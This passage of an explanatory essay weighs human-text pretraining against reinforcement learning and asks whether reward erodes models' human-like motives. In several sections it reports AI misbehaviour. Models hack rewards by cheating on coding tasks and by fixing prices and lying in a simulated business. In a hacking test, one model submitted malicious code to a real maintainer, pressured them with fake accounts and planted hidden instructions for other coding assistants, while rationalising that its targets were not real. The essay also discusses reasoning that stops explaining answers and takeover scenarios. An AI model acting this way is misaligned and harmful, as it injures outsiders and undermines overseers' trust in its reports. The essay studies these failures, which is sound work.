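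But the generated data was a tiny part of the training. The largest model was then trained on 98 billion tokens of web text, about 600 times as much. On school mathematics problems, a 1.6-billion-parameter model's pass@32 rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%.

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) tested cellular automata and two other kinds of generated data, and found that their benefits shrank as the amount of human text grew. With a fixed amount of computation, spending all of it on human text worked better, even when only 100 million tokens of text were available and the model had to train on them several times. The two studies reached different conclusions about whether the extra stage is worth the computation, but in both, the models still learned language from human text. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) likewise presents abstract data as a complement to ordinary text, because it can teach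 abilities that ordinary text teaches poorly.

Some small systems do without human text in other ways. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes a 12-layer model that learned to predict random rewritings of strings made from 20 symbols, and was then trained by reinforcement learning to reach a target string. None of the rewritings it had imitated were attempts to solve a problem. In *ZeroHero* (2026), agents with up to 50 million parameters start from random weights, but they first imitate the successful attempts of a larger language model, so human text still influences them through that model.

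### How pretraining affects later learning from reward

If some human data is necessary, developers need to know how much of their computation to use for learning from it. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with chess, where they could control the training data and check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games from Lichess, using up to about 52 billion tokens.

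Next, they trained the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. The continuations consisted of chess moves, so the models' reasoning contained no English. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, on chess puzzles. A model received a reward of 1 if it found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise.

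Better pretraining led to both a higher score and faster improvement. Shen and colleagues summarise this in a formula for the share of puzzles a model solves at the first attempt:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C_{\mathrm{RL}}}{C_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss after pretraining, $N$ is its number of parameters and $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens. $C_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the computation spent on reinforcement learning, and $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount. $f$ gives the score when $C_{\mathrm{RL}} = C_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and this score is higher when the loss is lower. $g$ gives the gain in score from each tenfold increase in $C_{\mathrm{RL}}$, and this gain is larger for models pretrained on more games. If the gain is 4 percentage points for one model and 8 for another, a hundredfold increase adds 8 points to the first model's score and 16 to the second's.

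The formula applies only while scores are still rising, because no model can solve more than 100% of the puzzles. Within that range, puzzle scores were closely linked to pretraining loss. At the largest amount of reinforcement learning considered, ranking the models by pretraining loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by puzzle score, with a correlation of magnitude 0.99.

The best way to divide computation between pretraining on human games and reinforcement learning on puzzles depended on the total budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% at low budgets to 32% at higher ones. A poorly pretrained model gains little from reward, so a small budget is better used on human games. Once the model plays reasonably well, more games help less, and puzzles become a better use of additional computation. These results are for the first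 attempt at each puzzle. When the larger models had 16 attempts, reinforcement learning hardly helped, and additional pretraining often helped more.

The study also adds evidence to the dispute over whether reinforcement learning only makes a model's already likely answers more likely. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought a correct move into the top three from a probability below 5%, but it also raised the probability of wrong moves more often than it did on easy puzzles. The models learned to consider more alternatives, but not to look much further ahead, and they still did poorly on continuations of more than five moves.

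Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model with 1 billion parameters. They saved versions of it after pretraining on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, then trained each version on mathematics problems. Versions with more pretraining scored higher and improved faster.

Every model in the study was pretrained on human games. The results show that more pretraining helps such models, but the curves can't be extended to a model without pretraining, so we can't tell from them whether human games were necessary. AlphaZero showed that a program can learn chess without human games.

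A model without pretraining would probably have failed in this study, partly because of how the task was set up. It would have had to write each move as four tokens from a vocabulary of 81, so if it chose tokens at random, it would write a particular move about once in 43 million attempts. AlphaZero didn't face this problem because it chose only among legal moves and learned from the result of every game.

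### Using rewards during pretraining

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, argue that models should be trained with reward instead of next-token prediction from the beginning. Most human text gives conclusions without the reasoning behind them. A model that sees "3 × 4 = 12" can memorise the answer or exploit a superficial pattern instead of learning to multiply. Han and colleagues fear that a model with these habits can't learn better ways to reason through later reinforcement learning.

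Han and colleagues' main evidence comes from Go on a 9 by 9 board. They compared an agent trained only by reinforcement learning with agents that first imitated top players and then learned from reward, with a penalty for departing from human play. The agent trained without human games won 92% of its games against agents with a strong penalty and 66% against agents with a weaker one. The experiment therefore shows more clearly that the penalty did harm than that the human games did. Han and colleagues accept that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both kinds of agent could reach the same policy. In StarCraft, a similar penalty helped a great deal, because the program could not easily rediscover what people knew.

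They also tested a small language model on finding vectors at right angles to a given one. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on new questions from 89% to 93%, but it reached only 80% when it imitated correct answers before the reinforcement learning. Those answers contained no reasoning, and the model learned to reply without any. This is a good argument against training on bare answers, but the model had already learned from human text in both cases.

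Han and colleagues concede that rewards would be too rare for reinforcement learning from scratch to work in natural language. They suggest starting with artificial tasks that use few symbols, then making them harder and eventually moving to language. Two of them later worked on the cellular automata study, which tests part of this plan but trains models by prediction instead of reward.

Two other methods apply rewards to human text itself. In Reinforcement Pre-Training (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a model reasons about a passage before predicting how it continues, and receives a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the text and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers started from a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers. Training raised its accuracy on the hardest tokens of mathematical text from 20.4% to 23.8%. After ordinary RLVR, the model scored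 58.3% on a set of reasoning problems, compared with 52.7% for a version that went through RLVR without this stage.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, give a more graded reward. The model writes a short thought $c$ before it predicts the next token $x_t$, and earns

$$r(c) = \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar{p}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the prediction of a slightly older copy of the model that writes no thought. If the thought raises the probability of the actual next token from 20% to 40%, it earns 0.69. If it lowers the probability to 10%, it earns −0.69. This works on any text, since the text itself serves as the checker.

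The method raised the average score of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0, while ordinary pretraining on the same text raised it only to 30.9. After identical post-training, the version trained with the method scored 42.5 and the ordinary version 39.9. Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that the advantage remained when the ordinary version received 35 times as much text so that both used the same amount of computation.

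Both methods reward what Christiano called thinking in order to predict what people write. The thoughts need not resemble human reasoning, because the only test is whether they improve the prediction. The methods could help a model learn more from the same human text, but they still need that text for the model to predict, and in these experiments they started from models that had already learned from a great deal of it.

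### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, make the broadest case for relying less on human data. Their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that imitation can make a system competent at many things but is unlikely to take it beyond what people know. They expect the most capable future agents to learn mainly by acting in the world over long periods, with rewards based on measurable results instead of people's opinions of their answers.

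Silver and Sutton also worry that imitating human thought preserves its mistakes. A system trained on the ideas of a thousand years ago might explain physical events in religious terms, and it could discover the error only by making predictions and testing them. This argument supports using experiments and checkable rewards, but a system can use them without starting from random weights. One of the essay's examples, DeepMind's theorem-proving system AlphaProof, began with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

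Two companies, Silver's Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab, are testing whether AI systems can learn without human text. A convincing result would be a system that starts without such text and matches a pretrained language model at a task such as programming or scientific research, using a comparable amount of computation. The successes in Go and chess don't show that this is possible, because few tasks are as easy to simulate and score. Shen and colleagues wrote in 2026 that learning from experience alone is not yet practical for reasoning in language models, and that reinforcement learning for these models always starts from a pretrained model.

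Human text is useful in practice because a model trained on it first gets early rewards much more often. Training on existing text also takes less computation than reinforcement learning, which has to generate new attempts throughout training, a drawback that Han and colleagues acknowledge. Starting from human data need not limit a system to human ability, as AlphaGo Master showed. Guo and colleagues suspect that human reasoning restricts exploration, and they could still be right for some tasks, but R1-Zero can't confirm this because its base model had already learned from human reasoning.

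Human text also contains information that practice in a simulator can't supply. A system could in principle rediscover arithmetic by running programs, but it would have to learn the meaning of English words and the events of 1789 from people, by reading or by talking to them. Lee and colleagues hope eventually to pretrain models entirely on generated data and then teach them meaning from a small, carefully chosen body of text. The evidence so far counts against replacing most human text this way, because generated data helps less as human text becomes more plentiful, and training repeatedly on even a little human text can work better than training on generated data.

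## What strong reinforcement learning does to human resemblance

A language model begins reinforcement learning with habits it copied from people. The reward scores results, so a human habit lasts only if it helps the model earn reward, if it doesn't reduce the reward, or if a penalty keeps the model close to how it was before this training.

Suppose a base model writes half of its correct answers in full sentences and half in terse notes, and developers deduct 0.05 from the reward for full sentences. With β at 0.1, the reweighting formula gives a best policy that still writes 38% of its correct answers in full sentences. Without the KL penalty, the best policy never uses full sentences. With no deduction, only the KL penalty would keep the split even.

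### Walking without human examples

Simulated bodies show what reward produces when there are no human habits to start with. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017), Nicolas Heess and colleagues at DeepMind rewarded simulated figures mainly for moving forward over courses with gaps, hurdles and other obstacles. Their humanoid learned to run and jump, but it waved its arms oddly as it ran. The reward left out most of what keeps people from moving like that, such as fatigue and the risk of injury.

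Training with recordings of human movement made such figures look much more natural. In work that Josh Merel, Heess and others published the same year, a second network learned to tell recorded movement from simulated movement, and the figure earned reward for movements that this network classified as recorded. DeepMimic, a 2018 method by Xue Bin Peng and colleagues, rewarded a figure at every moment for matching a recorded clip, and separately for completing a task such as hitting a target.

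These figures started from random weights, so the reward didn't remove anything human from them. They show that many gaits can earn a reward for moving forward and the human one is unlikely to appear by itself. A language model starts out close to human behaviour, so how human it remains depends on how far the reward moves it.

### How written reasoning drifts

Drift from human resemblance should appear first in the reasoning that models write before they answer, because RL with verifiable rewards usually scores only the final answer. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. When training its successor, Guo and colleagues added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. They found that this slightly lowered performance, but accepted the loss to make the reasoning more readable. Mixing languages isn't especially inhuman, since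 bilingual people also do it. It matters more whether a reader can still follow the reasoning, and whether the reasoning leads to the answer.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured both. To find out whether the reasoning affects the answer, they cut it off after each token $k$, made the model answer at once, and compared the probability $p_k$ of its original answer with the probability $p_T$ after the full reasoning:

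$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

Here $T$ is the length of the reasoning and JS is a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. If the model gives its answer a probability of 10% during the first half of the reasoning and 90% during the second, the score is about 0.18 with natural logarithms. If the probability is 90% throughout, the score is zero, because the model's answer was already set before it wrote any reasoning.

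To measure readability, the researchers removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another language model. They checked whether that model reached the same answer with and without seeing the question. If it needed the question, the reasoning was too vague or incomplete to lead to an answer by itself. The test is lenient, since reasoning with missing steps can still pass.

They then trained Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning on 40 kinds of puzzle. The causal score fell on 19 of them and the readability score on 17. The causal score ended below 0.1 on 18 of the 40. Accuracy could improve even when the scores fell. On puzzles about rearranging a matrix, for instance, the model learned shortcuts, and its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. On geometry puzzles, however, it kept writing out the lines and intersections it needed, and both scores rose.

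This is probably because the model could solve many of these puzzles without reasoning in words. Where both scores ended low, a copy of the model trained to answer directly did about as well or better. Both scores rose reliably only where training raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. So reasoning can lose its human-readable content when it doesn't affect the reward, as expected from the formula.

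The damage was also avoidable. Imitating a small set of good worked solutions before reinforcement learning raised both scores, which kept improving during the reinforcement learning. Adding the two scores to the reward also worked, without needing those solutions or reducing accuracy. The experiment used a small model and fairly simple puzzles, whereas many frontier models work on problems they can't solve without writing out steps. Their written reasoning probably affects their answers more, but people may still be unable to read it.

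Under the persona selection model, whether reasoning stays legible depends on how the network treats it. Marks and colleagues suggest that it should stay legible if the network treats it as the Assistant's own thoughts, because a character's thoughts resemble human ones. But the network may treat it as scratch work for producing the Assistant's reply, in which case nothing about the character requires it to be readable. Marks and colleagues don't know which of these the network does.

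### Rewards with loopholes

A reward can also reinforce conduct that its designers would reject. Programmers call this *reward hacking*, and the driving policies that exploited their reward at traffic lights are a simple case. Language models do it too. Claude, for example, learned to cheat on coding tasks. In a related example, Marks and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations when it had to run a simulated business for maximum profit.

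People also fix prices and cheat on tests, so a model that learns to game its reward may still resemble a person, but one who has become less conscientious and more unscrupulous. Reward gaming is easier to distinguish from human cheating when the model's written reasoning no longer explains its answer. Yu and colleagues mention that other researchers have used a measure similar to their causal score to detect reward hacking in mathematics and code.

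Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a KL penalty is an unreliable defence against such conduct when the earlier model only predicts how a trusted person would act. Such a model can't rule out everything the person would refuse to do.

If a person would never take a certain dishonest shortcut, a penalty for departing from the person's true behaviour would be infinite for a model that took it. But a predictor trained on 1,000 cases in which the person declined the shortcut might still give it a probability of one in 1,002, by a standard rule for estimating the chance of something that has never been observed. A policy that always takes the shortcut has a divergence of 6.9 from this predictor. With the penalty's weight, β, at 0.1, the penalty is only 0.69, so a reward of 1 for the shortcut would outweigh it. The penalty therefore keeps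 the model near behaviour to which the predictor assigns some probability, and that includes things the person would never do.

### Attacking someone the model had called real

The clearest recent evidence about conduct comes from an accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it had access to the real internet too. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment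 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs.

During the attack, the model called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Mistaking them for part of the exercise would be less worrying than not caring that they were real, so Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether such a mistake explained the attack. They took the summary the model was working from just before it submitted the code, and inserted up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it direct questions about the situation.

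With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack or prepared to in all 25 runs. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in three of 25. The prohibition therefore had a much larger effect than the clarifications, which had almost none even though the model could conclude from them that the attack was wrong.

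Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The five included models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, however, only three models still showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did: Mythos 5 and two versions of Claude Opus.

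Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument in Mythos 5's reasoning, and every one they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. One argument was that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although many human programmers keep such files. Another was that no responsible test would require attacking a stranger, which assumes that the test required the attack. The researchers interpret this pattern as a form of motivated reasoning, directed at finishing the task.

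In these results, a model's stated values differ from its conduct, but the results don't show which stage of training caused the gap. The researchers hypothesise that reinforcement learning on long tasks may have favoured whatever reasoning let the model finish. Safety training may also have covered direct questions better than long hacking tasks. Pretraining could have contributed too, because human writing is full of people who excuse what they want to do. Järviniemi and colleagues lacked the training details needed to decide between such explanations. People often show a similar gap, condemning in general what they do under pressure to get a job done.

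A larger test placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six did so in 8% or fewer. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because its reasoning in 89% of runs included the claim that its tool results were fabricated. Mythos 5.1, a later version of Mythos 5, made the attempt in only 0.3% of runs. However, the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that their values were being tested, which may partly explain their good conduct, so the drop is not clear evidence that developers can repair the problem.

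### Whether selection for competence dilutes kindness

The dispute about motives concerns what will happen as more of a model's abilities come from reward. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes attributes language models' kindness to imitation. By contrast, he expects algorithms that search for whatever achieves a goal to be ruthless unless someone finds a way to prevent it. Such an algorithm turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying", because a lie lowers the reward only if someone catches it. Byrnes has also given the example of a Pac-Man player that first imitates people who were kind to the ghosts. If it then trains on the game's score, it will soon stop being kind to them.

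Byrnes applies this to his example of language models sealed off to develop new science. To make progress, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, he expects errors would build up until the process failed. So they would have to select ideas by whether they work, and over time the effects of this selection would replace those of pretraining. If each round of learning replaced 5% of a model's habits, less than 8% of the original habits would be left after 50 rounds.

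That calculation shows how imitation could lose its influence, but whether the model also loses its kindness depends on what guides the selection. A commenter objected that a model which had absorbed human social instincts could use them in choosing what to learn next, as people do. People have developed science for centuries by keeping what works, without becoming ruthless. A reply follows from Byrnes's account of people, in which evolution gave human brains social instincts that every generation is born with, so centuries of selecting ideas can't dilute them. A model has only what it copied, so nothing would restore a trait that training had worn away.

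Byrnes attributes the abilities of today's models to imitation, so their kindness isn't evidence against his view. His prediction about models whose abilities come mostly from reward could more easily be proved wrong. The commenter thought that language models with reinforcement learning and better memory could probably do open-ended science, and that developers would probably make them ruthless by accident.

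Marks and colleagues are less pessimistic. In their experience, even though developers greatly increased post-training during 2025, the persona account did not become a worse guide to how AI assistants behave. This is an informal impression from researchers at one company, and it predates the July incident. They also think the account could become much less useful.

They give two reasons for a change. More post-training gives a network more opportunity to learn goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from any character, as AlphaZero must have done, since it had no human characters to draw on. Future tasks may also not suit a human-like character, such as working with industrial sensors or genomic data, or directly running equipment in hundreds of factories. However, descriptions of each generation of assistants, and conversations with them, become part of the text that trains the next.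 Later models may therefore have a well-developed AI character to adopt even where no human one fits.

### Pure imitation and safety

If reward is what endangers human-like motives, a system that learned only by imitation might avoid the danger. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that such a system would very probably not cause human extinction. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would accept its extinction. A system that took control and then let humanity die out would be imitating people very poorly, and better training in imitation should make such behavior less likely.

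Cohen and Hutter spend most of the paper answering arguments that something inside an imitator could take over. One argument is that good prediction requires choosing what to think about, and a part of the network that makes these choices in order to predict well might realise that it could predict better with all the world's computers, and try to seize them. They reply that this part would need a model of how its choices affect the outside world, but in all its experience those choices have affected only the calculation it is part of. A model of just that calculation explains the experience equally well and is much simpler, so training should favour it. The reply is plausible for a part that exists only to improve predictions, though it relies on an assumption about which explanations are simple for neural networks.

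One critic of the main argument pointed out that nobody has had the power to dominate everyone else, so there is no record of what people would do with it. Some would surely use it. This weakens the claim that an imitator would not take control more than it weakens the claim that an imitator would not let humanity die out.

A more practical objection is that developers want systems that can do more than people. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says there is no reason to expect pure imitation to exceed the ability of the people it copies. That claim is too strong, because the chess models outplayed the players they imitated, but they did it by removing errors. Byrnes also doubts that a frozen imitator can keep learning. If developers fix this by letting it learn from results, it is no longer a pure imitator, and the safety argument no longer applies to it. Wyeth's alternative, a system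 that imitates the way people learn, would avoid this problem, but nobody has built one yet.

Cohen and Hutter's conclusion therefore doesn't apply to today's leading assistants, which all learn from reward after pretraining. They gave a reason to trust imitation, but with two coauthors they also found the KL penalty unreliable, which is a reason to doubt that a penalty can preserve imitation's safety in a system trained on reward.

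### What would favour each side

The most direct test would be to save many versions of one model during a long period of reinforcement learning and put each in the same unfamiliar situations. In some of these situations, but not all, the model would have to fail at its task to treat people decently. The models would also have to treat the situations as real, which the newest ones often don't.

If Byrnes is right, a model will first stop acting decently where decency makes it less successful, and its decency will keep declining as it learns more of its skills from reward, even if its answers to direct questions stay kind. It would count against his view if a model that had learned most of its skills from reward still gave up success to avoid harming strangers, even though no rule or penalty covered the case. That result would show that competence and human-like kindness can grow together.

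If the persona account is right, a model's behaviour will continue to make sense as that of one character. Rewarding the model for cheating should make it behave worse in other ways, and telling it during training that the cheating is allowed should still prevent this. Evidence against the account would be a heavily trained model that regularly pursued a goal fitting neither the Assistant nor any other character, especially if the internal features for human traits no longer predicted what it did. The Mythos 5 attack doesn't settle the question, because human writing has many characters who rationalise.

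Testing Cohen and Hutter's view requires a system that has never learned from reward. Their view would gain support if increasingly capable imitators, given unusual power in a simulation, stayed within the range of what people do in the same simulation, and would lose support if the imitators pursued goals that none of their demonstrators had. To answer the objection about usefulness, such a system would also have to keep up with reward-trained models on work that takes people months and requires them to learn something new.
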